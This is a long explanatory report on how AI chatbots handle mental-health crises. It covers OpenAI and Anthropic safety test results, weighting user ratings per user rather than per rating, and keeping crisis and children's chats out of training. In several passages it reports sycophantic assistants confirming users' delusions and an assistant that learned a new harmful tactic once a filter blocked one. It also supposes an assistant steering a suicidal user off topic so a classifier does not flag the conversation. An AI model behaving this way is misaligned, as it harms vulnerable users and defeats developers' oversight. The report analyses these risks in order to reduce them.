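The live-traffic estimate comes closest to what users experienced, but it is hard to check. Each kind of conversation involves 0.15% of weekly users or fewer, so small changes in detection can change the figures. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. The estimate also counts every response that falls short of a guide, whether the fault is minor or dangerous, so a 65% fall in such responses needn't mean 65% less severe harm.

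Even the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses, about as often as the contractors who trained InstructGPT. Still, all three measures improved in all three areas, and OpenAI made the change within seven weeks of releasing the August model. The update also had little effect on one unrelated skill, as accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%. That fits the supporters' claim that a developer can fix crisis responses without making the assistant much worse at everything else, though a single test can't establish it.

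### Results for newer models

OpenAI has since moved to tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the assistant writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of assistant messages that complied with its safety policies. OpenAI announced that the August 2026 release gave Luna to Free and Go users and Sol to Plus and Pro subscribers.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
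|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% for the June model to 9.9% for Sol, an increase OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. The test exposed the problem, but the episode shows that a new model can lose protection that an earlier one had.

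These scores are also averages over messages, so they don't show how failures are distributed across conversations. Sol's 90.1% is compatible with violations that occur at random, in which case about 65% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one. It is also compatible with violations that cluster together, so that a tenth of conversations are bad throughout and the rest are fine.

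In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas while being less likely to refuse harmless requests. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors. OpenAI has since continued to replace its models, and MacRumors (2026) reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol reached ChatGPT on November 23.

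Developers can also repair a weak point by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of each conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. The next month, it reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing.

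Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the system prompt again helped. A developer can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model. But instructions on claude.ai don't protect someone who reaches the same model through another company's app, unless that company writes its own.

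### Who grades the tests

Critics object that the developer defines a bad response, chooses the test conversations, and often has another model grade the answers. If the developer's guidelines are mistaken, an assistant trained to follow them can still score well. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues argue that existing mental-health evaluations lack clinical validation (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*).

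OpenAI's use of clinicians partly addresses this, as does its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The test is open, so people outside the company can examine it. But OpenAI led its development, so tests by outsiders carry more weight on this point.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026) describes one such test. The researchers wrote 79 prompts expressing symptoms of psychosis, such as paranoia, grandiosity and hallucinations, and matched each with a control prompt of similar length and style. They sent every prompt, in a fresh session, once to each of three versions of ChatGPT: the paid GPT-5 Auto, the older paid GPT-4o, and the free product. Clinicians who didn't know which version had written a response rated it as appropriate,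 somewhat appropriate or inappropriate.

All three versions of ChatGPT did much worse on the psychotic prompts than on the controls, and two accounts find a large gap between the free and paid versions. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts with the free version and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives 26 times for the free version and about eight for the paid one.

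Odds ratios this large can sound even worse than they are. If 5% of control responses had received a poor rating, 26-fold odds would mean about 58% of responses to psychotic prompts received one, roughly 12 times the control rate. Eightfold odds would mean about 30%.

The gap matters because most people use the free product, and people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. A developer that reserves its safest model for subscribers could leave its most vulnerable users with the weakest protection. OpenAI's August 2026 scores show no such gap, with Luna and Sol within about a point of each other in every area. These scores are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests and can't be compared directly with the clinicians' ratings.

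The study also found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto, whereas OpenAI's clinicians had found a clear improvement. The two results may not conflict. With only 79 psychotic prompts, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It may also have tested GPT-5 before the October update, because its ratings data appeared on November 19, 2025, less than seven weeks after that update. Both results are for models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

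A more recent outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, examined product features as well as responses. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but these discussions triggered no parental alerts. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

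In August, OpenAI had reported that Sol met its standards for teenagers on 98.7% of hard self-harm tests. Both findings can be true, because the score covers what the model writes, while parental alerts depend on a separate system. When a developer relies on several safeguards, outsiders need to test each of them.

### Long conversations

Safeguards that work on a single message may weaken as a conversation goes on. Amandeep Jutla, who co-wrote the *JAMA Psychiatry* study, told Dolan that it may understate the danger for this reason. Many reported cases of delusion involved very long conversations, and the study tested only one message at a time.

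Developers have responded with longer tests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Anthropic has a newer model take over partway through real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental-health struggles, including some that older Claude models handled badly. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so correcting a conversation that has gone badly is harder than handling one well from the start.

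OpenAI has also trained its models to connect warning signs that emerge over a conversation, even when no single message is alarming. It has added a safeguard called safety context, which combines signals from separate conversations. These measures address much of the objection for acute crises, but they do less for dependence that builds over months, because each conversation may look harmless.

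### Harms that nobody has listed

Separate safeguards work best against harms the developer has already identified. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and it did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October 2025. Developers also list different harms. In one system card, Anthropic groups its mental-health tests into two categories, suicide and self-harm and disordered eating, while OpenAI's main categories include psychosis and emotional reliance.

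OpenAI's own scores suggest that protection against one harm doesn't easily extend to others. The August 2025 model scored 87% and 81% on two existing self-harm tests, but 27% and 51% on the new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance. The new tests may have been harder, but we would also expect a large gap if safety training mostly fixes the problems it covers.

Approval signals can still influence every conversation that the safeguards miss. A user who ends a relationship because the assistant confirmed a false suspicion may show no sign of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or attachment to the chatbot. Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem in their booking experiment, where filtering stopped one harmful tactic but the assistant learned another.

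Supporters reply that the list can grow, and that it already covers many of the gravest harms. MentalHealthBench, for instance, extends testing from emergencies to everyday stress and difficult relationships. They can also point out that a new objective wouldn't remove the need to identify harm, since training for the worst-off users or worst conversations still requires a score to identify them.

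## The case for counting each user once instead of each rating

Besides adding separate safeguards, a developer can change the approval signal itself by choosing how much each person's ratings count. Per-rating weighting pools all the ratings equally, so someone who leaves 50 ratings has 50 times the influence of someone who leaves one. Per-user weighting gives both people the same total influence. It is easy to implement because the developer needs only a count of each account's ratings and doesn't have to guess who is vulnerable.

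### How ten people can outvote ninety

Suppose 100 people rate an assistant. Ninety of them leave one rating each, and the other ten leave 50 each. Those ten people supply 500 of the 590 ratings, or 85%. If they like flattery and everyone else dislikes it, flattery gets 85% approval if each rating is counted and 10% if each person is counted once.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when people disagree, a standard reward model amounts to majority voting. Pooling counts ratings rather than users, so ten people can form a majority if they submit enough ratings.

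Let user $i$ leave $m_i$ ratings with mean $\bar r_i$, and let $N$ be the number of people who leave any. The two averages are

$$\bar r_{\text{rating}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\bar r_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad \bar r_{\text{user}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar r_i .$$

A developer can also choose something in between. Multiplying each rating by $m_i^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, gives

$$\bar r_\gamma = \frac{\sum_i m_i^{\,1-\gamma}\,\bar r_i}{\sum_i m_i^{\,1-\gamma}} .$$

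Setting $\gamma = 0$ counts every rating equally, and $\gamma = 1$ counts every user equally. To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies each rating's contribution to the training loss by the same factor. In the example, the 90 people who dislike flattery gain the majority once $\gamma$ passes about 0.44.

Counting each user once makes the average noisier, because it concentrates the weight on fewer ratings. If every rating is equally noisy, an average with weights $w_k$ is as precise as an unweighted average of $(\sum_k w_k)^2 / \sum_k w_k^2$ ratings.

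| Weighting | Share of influence held by the ten heavy raters | Equivalent number of equally weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Per-rating ($\gamma = 0$) | 85% | 590 |
| Halfway ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 44% | 258 |
| Per-user ($\gamma = 1$) | 10% | 111 |

Per-user weighting wastes about four-fifths of the data only if everyone has the same underlying opinion. If people differ, 50 ratings from one person give a precise estimate of that person's opinion but no information about anyone else's. When differences between people are the main source of noise, the per-rating average in the example is only as precise as an equal average over 14 people, while the per-user average has the precision of all 100. Per-user weighting gives the less noisy estimate of general opinion here if the variance between people is more than about an eighth of the variance within one person's ratings.

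Weighting users equally can also give more influence to people who rate carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes ranking users by attentiveness and dropping the least attentive before training. The cutoff had to balance the quality of the data against the quantity, and under one assumed distribution of attentiveness, keeping 80% of users worked best. This is a reason to give careful raters more weight, but people who rate often aren't necessarily careful, so a developer could do this without favoring them.

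Counting each user once also improves security by limiting the influence of any one account. *LLM Hypnosis* showed that feedback from very few users can change a model for everyone.

### How concentrated use and feedback are

Real use can be more lopsided than the example. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users have only one conversation, and around 99% have fewer than ten. Only 837 have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

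A few heavy users can change what a whole collection of conversations seems to show. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that over a third of the more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations they studied involved generating fiction. Power users dominated this activity. Some repeatedly asked for variations of the same story, sometimes for months, and one returned to the same character in more than 30 similar conversations. The share of conversations therefore doesn't show how many people use the assistant for fiction.

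WildChat probably isn't typical. It identifies users by a scrambled internet address, so one person can appear as several users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat has too many power users. Copilot use was still heavily skewed, with many people active on only a few days and a small share active on many days.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that heavy Copilot users differed from light ones almost from the start. They wrote more complex messages and used the assistant more for professional tasks, and individual habits changed little over six months. Heavy users therefore seem to be a different group with different uses for the assistant, rather than ordinary users with more practice. Their ratings may not predict what everyone else would come to like, which makes counting them extra more harmful.

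#### Emotional use of ChatGPT

The largest study of emotional use is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran automated classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for cues such as loneliness, affection toward the assistant and requests for emotional support. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users on any day joined a heavy-use group, which they followed for the rest of the study.

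The most detailed analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. For most cues, most of these users showed the cue in less than 1% of their conversations or not at all. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. These are rates for each user, so the concentration isn't just a result of some people talking more.

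Heavy users showed emotional cues more often than a random sample of voice users, in some cases more than twice as often. But differences were small in a survey with 4,076 responses, where heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Heavy use alone is therefore a weak sign of emotional reliance. The study also didn't report who rated responses, so it can't show whether the most emotional users dominate ratings as they dominate emotional conversations.

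#### How few people give feedback

Explicit ratings come from a small minority. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers gave no ratings, even though the researchers had selected people who used the assistant fairly often.

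Developers can give rare feedback much more influence than its share suggests. To train Meta's reward model on Love reactions, Han and colleagues increased the share of loved responses from about 0.1% in ordinary use to 10% of the training examples. Those reactions tended to cluster in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

Their live test also counted every prompt equally. In their calculation, the 28% rise meant about 1,280 Love reactions per million prompts instead of 1,000. A few hundred users, or fewer if some reacted repeatedly, could account for the whole difference. They calculated the reported confidence interval as if every prompt were independent, so it is too narrow if the same people reacted repeatedly. Averaging by user would have shown how widely the improvement was shared.

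### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Heavy users can dominate training even when nobody clicks a rating. An early example comes from Chai Research, which runs an app with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, ask for a different response or give a high star rating. The chatbot usually wrote four candidate responses, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward.

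Chai's training data had a separate row for every chatbot message, so long conversations counted more than short ones. The simplest label made this imbalance worse by treating a message as engaging if the user replied to it. A user who received 200 messages before leaving would contribute 199 positive rows and one negative row, while a user who left after the first message would contribute only one negative row. For each such long conversation, 198 users would have to leave after the first message for the negative rows to equal the positive ones.

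The method succeeded by Chai's own measures. A reward model trained on 12 million rows to predict whether users would reply made conversations about 51% longer. In another test, a reward model that also predicted whether users would ask for a different response raised the share of users still active after 30 days by about 30%. Rewards based on star ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%. Chai had asked for ratings on 5% of responses, and 84% of those ratings were the maximum four stars, so they did little to distinguish good responses from adequate ones.

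Counting each user once would have stopped one person's long conversation from outweighing many short ones. But the reward would still have favored whatever kept people talking.

### Weighting by activity in a deployed assistant

The phone company OPPO has tested a milder form of reweighting on real users, as Shi, Chen and colleagues describe in *InitGen* (September 2026). The company's Xiaobu Assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users, suggests a few questions when someone opens it. The team trained the model that writes these questions on whether users clicked any of them. They used KTO, which learns from good and bad labels and which Williams and colleagues used in their simulations.

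Very active users supplied much of the data and also clicked more often. To reduce their influence, the team sorted users into groups by activity and gave each record the weight

$$w_u = \sigma(c_{\text{avg}} - c_{\text{group}}) + 0.5,$$

where $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the average click rate over all users and $c_{\text{group}}$ is the rate in the user's activity group, both in percentage points. A group with an average click rate gets a weight of 1. A group that clicks one percentage point more often than average gets about 0.77.

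In a live test, adding this weight raised the click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, a reported gain of 5.7%. The gain was 9.0% among users who had clicked less than average in the past. Among those who had clicked more, it was 1.0%, which could be chance. The team calculated these gains from rounded rates. The raw counts give about 5.1% overall and 8.0% for users who had clicked less, so the pattern is the same. The full system raised clicks much more, but mostly because of other changes.

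This is useful evidence that giving heavy users less weight can help people neglected in training without obviously harming heavy users. But the team aimed to increase clicks and didn't test safety or wellbeing. They also studied only suggested questions, which are much simpler than an assistant's replies to someone in distress.

The weights were also far from per-user weighting. They could only range from 0.5 to 1.5, so a user with 50 records always had at least about 17 times the influence of a user with one. This test doesn't show whether full per-user weighting would have worked better or worse.

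### When reweighting makes little difference

Reweighting matters most when two groups of users want different things and the reward model can't distinguish them. It then has to give a response the same score for both groups, so the weights determine which group's preference prevails. In the flattery example, the ten heavy raters have 85% of the influence under per-rating weighting, so flattery wins unless the other 90 users dislike it more than five times as strongly as the ten like it. Under per-user weighting, it wins only if the ten like it more than nine times as strongly as the others dislike it.

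Now suppose the ten heavy raters always mention their long relationship with the assistant, and nobody else does. Per-user weighting divides the weight of all the ratings in those conversations by 50, so their average stays the same. The reward model can still learn that flattery gets high ratings in those conversations, just as it could if the group were rare.

Real systems fall between these two cases. Meta's Love model takes up to ten turns of conversation as input, which is often enough to distinguish someone seeking companionship from someone fixing a spreadsheet. It doesn't receive the user's identity, so two people who write similar messages still share a score.

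In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, used a language model to summarize each user's past conversations and gave the summary to both the assistant and the reward model. They kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, so people who had used the assistant once or twice had no influence. This personalization can serve unusual preferences that a pooled model would ignore. It also makes per-user weighting less effective as a safeguard, because the more information an assistant has about each user, the less that user's ratings are averaged with other people's.

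Reweighting the ratings doesn't balance the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which may come from a separate dataset. If heavy users wrote most of those prompts, the assistant still trains mostly on their conversations. A developer who wants users to count equally would have to balance both the ratings and the prompts, and could use weights or a cap like the one Ouyang's team placed on prompts from each user.

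### Muting the people most at risk

Per-user weighting would give less weight to heavy users, some of whom are among those in most danger. In the OpenAI and MIT analysis, emotional cues were most common among a small group of heavy users, and in the accompanying 981-person trial, longer use was associated with more emotional dependence.

People who are badly harmed by chatbots can be very heavy users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, including the chatbots' own, or about 20,600 per person. Some of these people had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Because the researchers selected people who reported harm, the study doesn't show that most heavy users come to harm.

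Counting such people less helps if they approve of the responses that harm them, because it reduces the pressure to give those responses to everyone. But if they complain, per-user weighting weakens the warning. Suppose the ten heavy raters in the example all give a thumbs down to a response that makes them feel worse, and the 90 others like it. Switching to per-user weighting lowers disapproval from 85% to 10%. Sharma's team found both approval and complaints about harmful responses among Claude users.

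Heavy users may also have a fair claim to more influence, because a change to an assistant's personality matters more to someone who talks to it for four hours a day than to someone who uses it twice a year. Supporters of per-user weighting can reply that the number of ratings is a poor measure of what someone has at stake, since many heavy users never rate anything, and that a person's wellbeing shouldn't count for more just because they submit more ratings. The right weight depends on whether the developer wants to know how many people a change helps or how much it affects them.

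One possible compromise is to weight praise per user but examine every complaint, however many one person makes. The developer would still have to read or classify the complaints before training on them, because people also complain when an assistant refuses a dangerous request, and giving those complaints full weight could make the assistant less safe.

The choice is easier for measuring harm than for training, because a developer has to commit to one weighting in training but can report both averages when monitoring. A total over messages would show how often harmful behavior occurred, while an average over people would better show how typical it was. Moore and colleagues averaged some of their results by participant so that the longest logs wouldn't dominate.

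### People who leave no ratings

Neither average includes users who never leave a rating ($m_i = 0$). The per-user average counts each rater once, and the $N$ in its formula is the number of people who left at least one rating. At least two-thirds of the Google developers would be missing from both averages.

People who quit also disappear from later data. Suppose 90 users score an assistant 0.8 and ten users it has harmed score it 0. The per-user average is 0.72. If those ten leave, next month's average rises to 0.8 even though the assistant hasn't changed. A developer comparing the two months could mistake the departure of harmed users for an improvement in the assistant.

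Nam and colleagues found a hint of this problem at Google, where developers who stopped using the coding assistant had tended to write more negative messages beforehand, though the correlation was only 0.15. Their method estimates satisfaction from the tone of a user's next message. It found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, compared with 0.6% for ratings. It still misses anyone who leaves without replying, and it is likely to count a user who welcomes a harmful response as satisfied.

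A developer could reach more people by asking for feedback instead of waiting for it, but it would have to choose carefully whom to ask. Chai requested ratings on a fixed share of responses, so a user with 1,000 responses could expect about 50 requests, while one with ten would probably get none. Picking users at random and asking each about one conversation would give everyone the same chance of being asked. The developer could also contact people who had stopped using the assistant, although those in the worst condition may be the least likely to answer.

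## The case for keeping crisis, sensitive and children's conversations out of training

Counting each user once limits the influence of heavy users, but the assistant still learns from the approval of people in crisis. A developer could instead leave their conversations out of the training data, along with other sensitive conversations and those of children. Supporters argue that this removes ratings that reward harmful responses and respects people who never meaningfully agreed to let a company train on what they said in a crisis.

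### Why exclude these conversations

Excluding crisis conversations from training stops the assistant from learning from users' ratings of them. If the assistant can recognize a crisis, giving these conversations less weight only slows that learning. If they are excluded, a user who gives a thumbs up after the assistant confirms their delusion no longer trains it to confirm other people's delusions.

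The argument about consent applies even if the ratings are accurate. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Most people never change a default, and the researchers doubt users understand what they are agreeing to. They also accuse OpenAI of using guilt to keep people opted in by labeling ChatGPT's training switch "Improve the model for everyone." The companies usually leave business customers out of training unless they opt in.

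Chats can also reveal more than a form or a search query would. King and colleagues give the example of someone who discloses that they have HIV and that they caught it by injecting drugs. A person in a suicidal crisis may explain why they want to die and who hurt them, and is unlikely to be thinking about data settings. Children can't legally consent to having their chats used for training.

An adult who left the training setting on while well did make a limited choice, and some people would be glad if their crisis helped the assistant treat someone else better. That is a reason to ask them for permission rather than rely on a default setting.

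These arguments require different remedies. A developer worried only about misleading ratings can delete the rating and keep the text, but must remove the text too if the concern is that a person objects to any use of their crisis.

### What developers do now

OpenAI can train its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who opted in, but King and colleagues report that it switched to an opt-out system in September 2025. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls whether Google trains its models on chats. The setting's predecessor was on by default for adults in March 2025. Meta let people opt out only in Brazil and Europe, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

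Rating a response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If a user who has opted out gives a ChatGPT response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google does something similar. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, and it keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. Anthropic normally keeps chats for 30 days if the user has declined training, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*, but it stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*.

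For anyone worried about misleading approval, rated conversations are the worst exception to a training opt-out. Someone in crisis may have opted out months earlier, but if they give a thumbs up to a reply that confirms a delusion, the developer may receive both the conversation and the misleading rating.

#### Sensitive topics

OpenAI has the clearest exclusion, but it covers only some health conversations. When OpenAI first tested a separate health space in ChatGPT, it kept every conversation held there out of training. But among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed the exclusion in July 2026, when it let users draw on their medical records in any conversation. OpenAI now keeps conversations that use connected medical records or Apple Health data out of the training of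 its foundation models, whatever the user's settings. Other health conversations follow the ordinary training setting, even when a user describes suicidal thoughts.

Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data with automated tools. Microsoft says it removes names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. These steps protect privacy but don't remove misleading approval. If an assistant confirms a user's belief that their neighbors are poisoning them, a model trained on that conversation learns the same behavior even with the neighbors' names removed.

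Google puts more of the burden on users, asking them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Meta has promised not to target ads using AI conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta to sell targeted ads based on this*. The promise doesn't cover training, but to keep it Meta has to identify conversations on these subjects, and it could use the same method to exclude them from training.

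#### Minors

Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, so in principle it has no children's conversations to keep out of training. According to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, it now uses age information from app stores to block some younger people, but a teenager who gets past the check will look like an adult in the data.

Google lets children under 13 use Gemini with a parent's permission and has said it won't train on their data, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link*. Google also tells parents that children shouldn't use Gemini to discuss personal problems or secrets. King and colleagues found that Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Microsoft excluded all signed-in users under 18 from training.

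OpenAI's policy for teenagers seems to have become less protective. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed training on their chats as off by default. A newer version of the help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, lists it as on, though the parent can turn it off. Parents who leave it on are allowing OpenAI to train on conversations that they can't read themselves.

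Meta said in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it excludes public posts by EU users under 18 from training. The announcement makes no such promise about their conversations with Meta AI, and King and colleagues judged in 2025 that Meta probably trained on older children's chats by default.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects personal information online from a child under 13. The act doesn't cover teenagers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its rule under the act in 2025. The rule forbids keeping children's information indefinitely, and companies now need separate consent to share it with a third party unless the sharing is integral to the service. The FTC said that sharing it to train AI isn't integral. But a company that trains its own model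 on chats it already holds isn't sharing them, so it doesn't need the separate consent.

A company that breaks privacy law may have to delete its model as well as its data. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the FTC made companies delete both the personal information they had misused and the algorithms they built with it. One involved children's health data collected by the company formerly known as Weight Watchers.

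The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter about data on a person's physical or mental health, banning its use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company's "legitimate interest" can justify using ordinary personal data but isn't one of these exceptions. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with EU users' chats, and King and colleagues found that every developer whose policies mentioned the regulation claimed legitimate interest as its basis for collecting data. A conversation about suicidal thoughts concerns mental health, so training on it would need further justification. Meta says its own approach complies with European law.

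US state laws restrict this training less. California's general privacy law treats health information as sensitive and lets residents limit its use, but doesn't ban its collection. The state's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users but doesn't restrict training on what those users write. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits the sale and sharing of users' messages, but doesn't stop a company from training its own model on them. For most adults and teenagers in the United States, developers therefore largely decide whether to exclude these conversations.

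### How exclusion would work

The developer runs a classifier over stored conversations to estimate how likely each is to involve a crisis, a sensitive subject or a child. The developer removes those that score above a threshold, ideally before any human reviewer reads them, and trains the reward model and the assistant on the rest. If an earlier version has already learned from the removed conversations, the developer has to start again from a model that hasn't, because deleting data doesn't undo past training. Anthropic and Meta promise only that they won't use deleted chats in future training.

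Suppose a developer has a million rated conversations, 2,000 of them with people in crisis. A classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The developer removes 1,600 crisis conversations and 9,980 ordinary ones, so 86% of the conversations it removes are ordinary, and 400 crisis conversations remain in the training data.

The 400 that remain matter more than their number suggests because they are likely to be the subtle cases, such as a user who never mentions suicide but has started giving away their belongings. If the assistant can recognize these users and they approve of harmful responses, it can still learn to give them those responses. Exclusion would then make the assistant safer only in obvious crises.

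Wrongly removing an ordinary conversation does much less harm. The classifier runs afterward, so the user never notices, whereas a live safeguard that misfires interrupts the conversation. The developer can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging. If doing so catches 95% of crises and flags 5% of everything else, only 100 crisis conversations remain, and the developer loses about 5% of its data. That loss will be uneven because the classifier will tend to flag conversations about grief, divorce or a sad novel, and the assistant may get worse at discussing them.

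Running the classifier later also lets it use the whole conversation, not just the opening messages. But privacy rules may limit it to that conversation. Anthropic separates ratings from the user's identity and doesn't combine them with the user's other conversations. If someone gives a thumbs up in one conversation on Monday and describes a manic episode in another on Tuesday, the classifier can't connect the two.

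A filter based on the user's situation gives the assistant less to exploit than one based on the assistant's behavior, because it removes good and bad responses alike. The filters that Williams and colleagues tried judged behavior, so subtler harms that looked acceptable stayed in the data and were still rewarded. Even with a filter based on the user's situation, an assistant could keep a conversation from being flagged by steering a suicidal user away from the subject, and the user's approval would still count in training.

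Excluding whole subjects from training would be simpler than finding individual crises, but the exclusion would be harder to keep narrow. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted beliefs, values and actions was concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle, healthcare and wellness. Removing only health conversations would miss one in which an assistant encourages someone to leave their partner over an imagined affair. Removing relationship conversations as well would exclude a large part of what people ask about their own lives.

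### What the assistant learns without crisis data

A reward model trained without crisis conversations will still score responses to people in crisis. It has to extrapolate from conversations about essays, recipes, code and holiday plans, where agreeing with the user is usually harmless and often helpful. An assistant that learns from these scores to praise users' plans might also praise a plan to stop taking a medication.

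The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Vulnerable users rated the harmful response 1 point higher than the safe one, and training increased how often the assistant gave it from 0.1% of the time to about 96%.

Suppose the developer drops those ratings, and the reward model, extrapolating from ordinary conversations, scores the harmful response half a point higher than the safe one. With the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, the assistant gives the harmful response about 13% of the time. That is a large improvement, but still about 130 times the starting rate. If the reward model scored both responses equally, the rate would stay at 1 in 1,000. To push it lower, the reward model would have to score the safe response higher, and excluding the ratings doesn't by itself ensure that.

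This calculation assumes that crisis conversations remain among the prompts used for reinforcement learning. If the developer removes them there too, training no longer directly optimizes the assistant's responses to them, and its behavior in a crisis depends on habits it learned elsewhere. Those habits could be good. Users often reward an assistant for correcting a formula or catching a bug, and some of that honesty might carry over to a conversation with someone who is delusional.

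Deleting sensitive conversations can also destroy evidence of an assistant's failures. Sharma's team could compare approval rates for harmful and ordinary conversations only because Anthropic had kept the conversations its users rated. Anthropic also needs real conversations for its tests in which a new model takes over a troubled conversation partway through. A developer that deleted every sensitive conversation would find it harder to notice that its assistant had started to confirm delusions.

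Leaving these conversations out may also make some users harder for an assistant to understand. Microsoft argues that training on more diverse conversations helps its models serve people with different languages and cultures. An assistant trained without teenagers' chats might not recognize the slang they use for self-harm. But it could learn the slang from other text, such as material written by people who work with teenagers, so this is a stronger reason to train on that material than on teenagers' private conversations.

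### Options between keeping and dropping

A developer doesn't have to choose between training on a crisis conversation as it stands and throwing it away.

| Option | Removes misleading ratings? | Avoids using a real person's crisis? | Provides a better target for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the text, discard the rating | Yes | No | No |
| Replace the rating with a clinician's judgment | Yes | No | Yes |
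| Write synthetic conversations | Only if the developer also drops the real ratings | Yes, unless it copies real ones | Yes |
| Use the conversation only for tests | Yes | No | No, but it reveals failures |

Discarding only the rating is the easiest change, but it can achieve little. The developer may still train the assistant on the crisis conversation, using a reward model trained on ordinary users' approval to score its responses. To prevent this, the developer would also have to switch off the approval reward whenever a prompt shows signs of crisis. The safety reward would then determine which response training favors, so it would have to distinguish gently questioning a delusion from gently confirming it.

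Clinicians can make that distinction. OpenAI relied on them for its October 2025 update, and it works with hundreds of physicians on scenarios and scoring guides for health. But OpenAI didn't report how using clinicians' judgments compares with simply dropping users' ratings, so the update's results don't show how much those judgments add.

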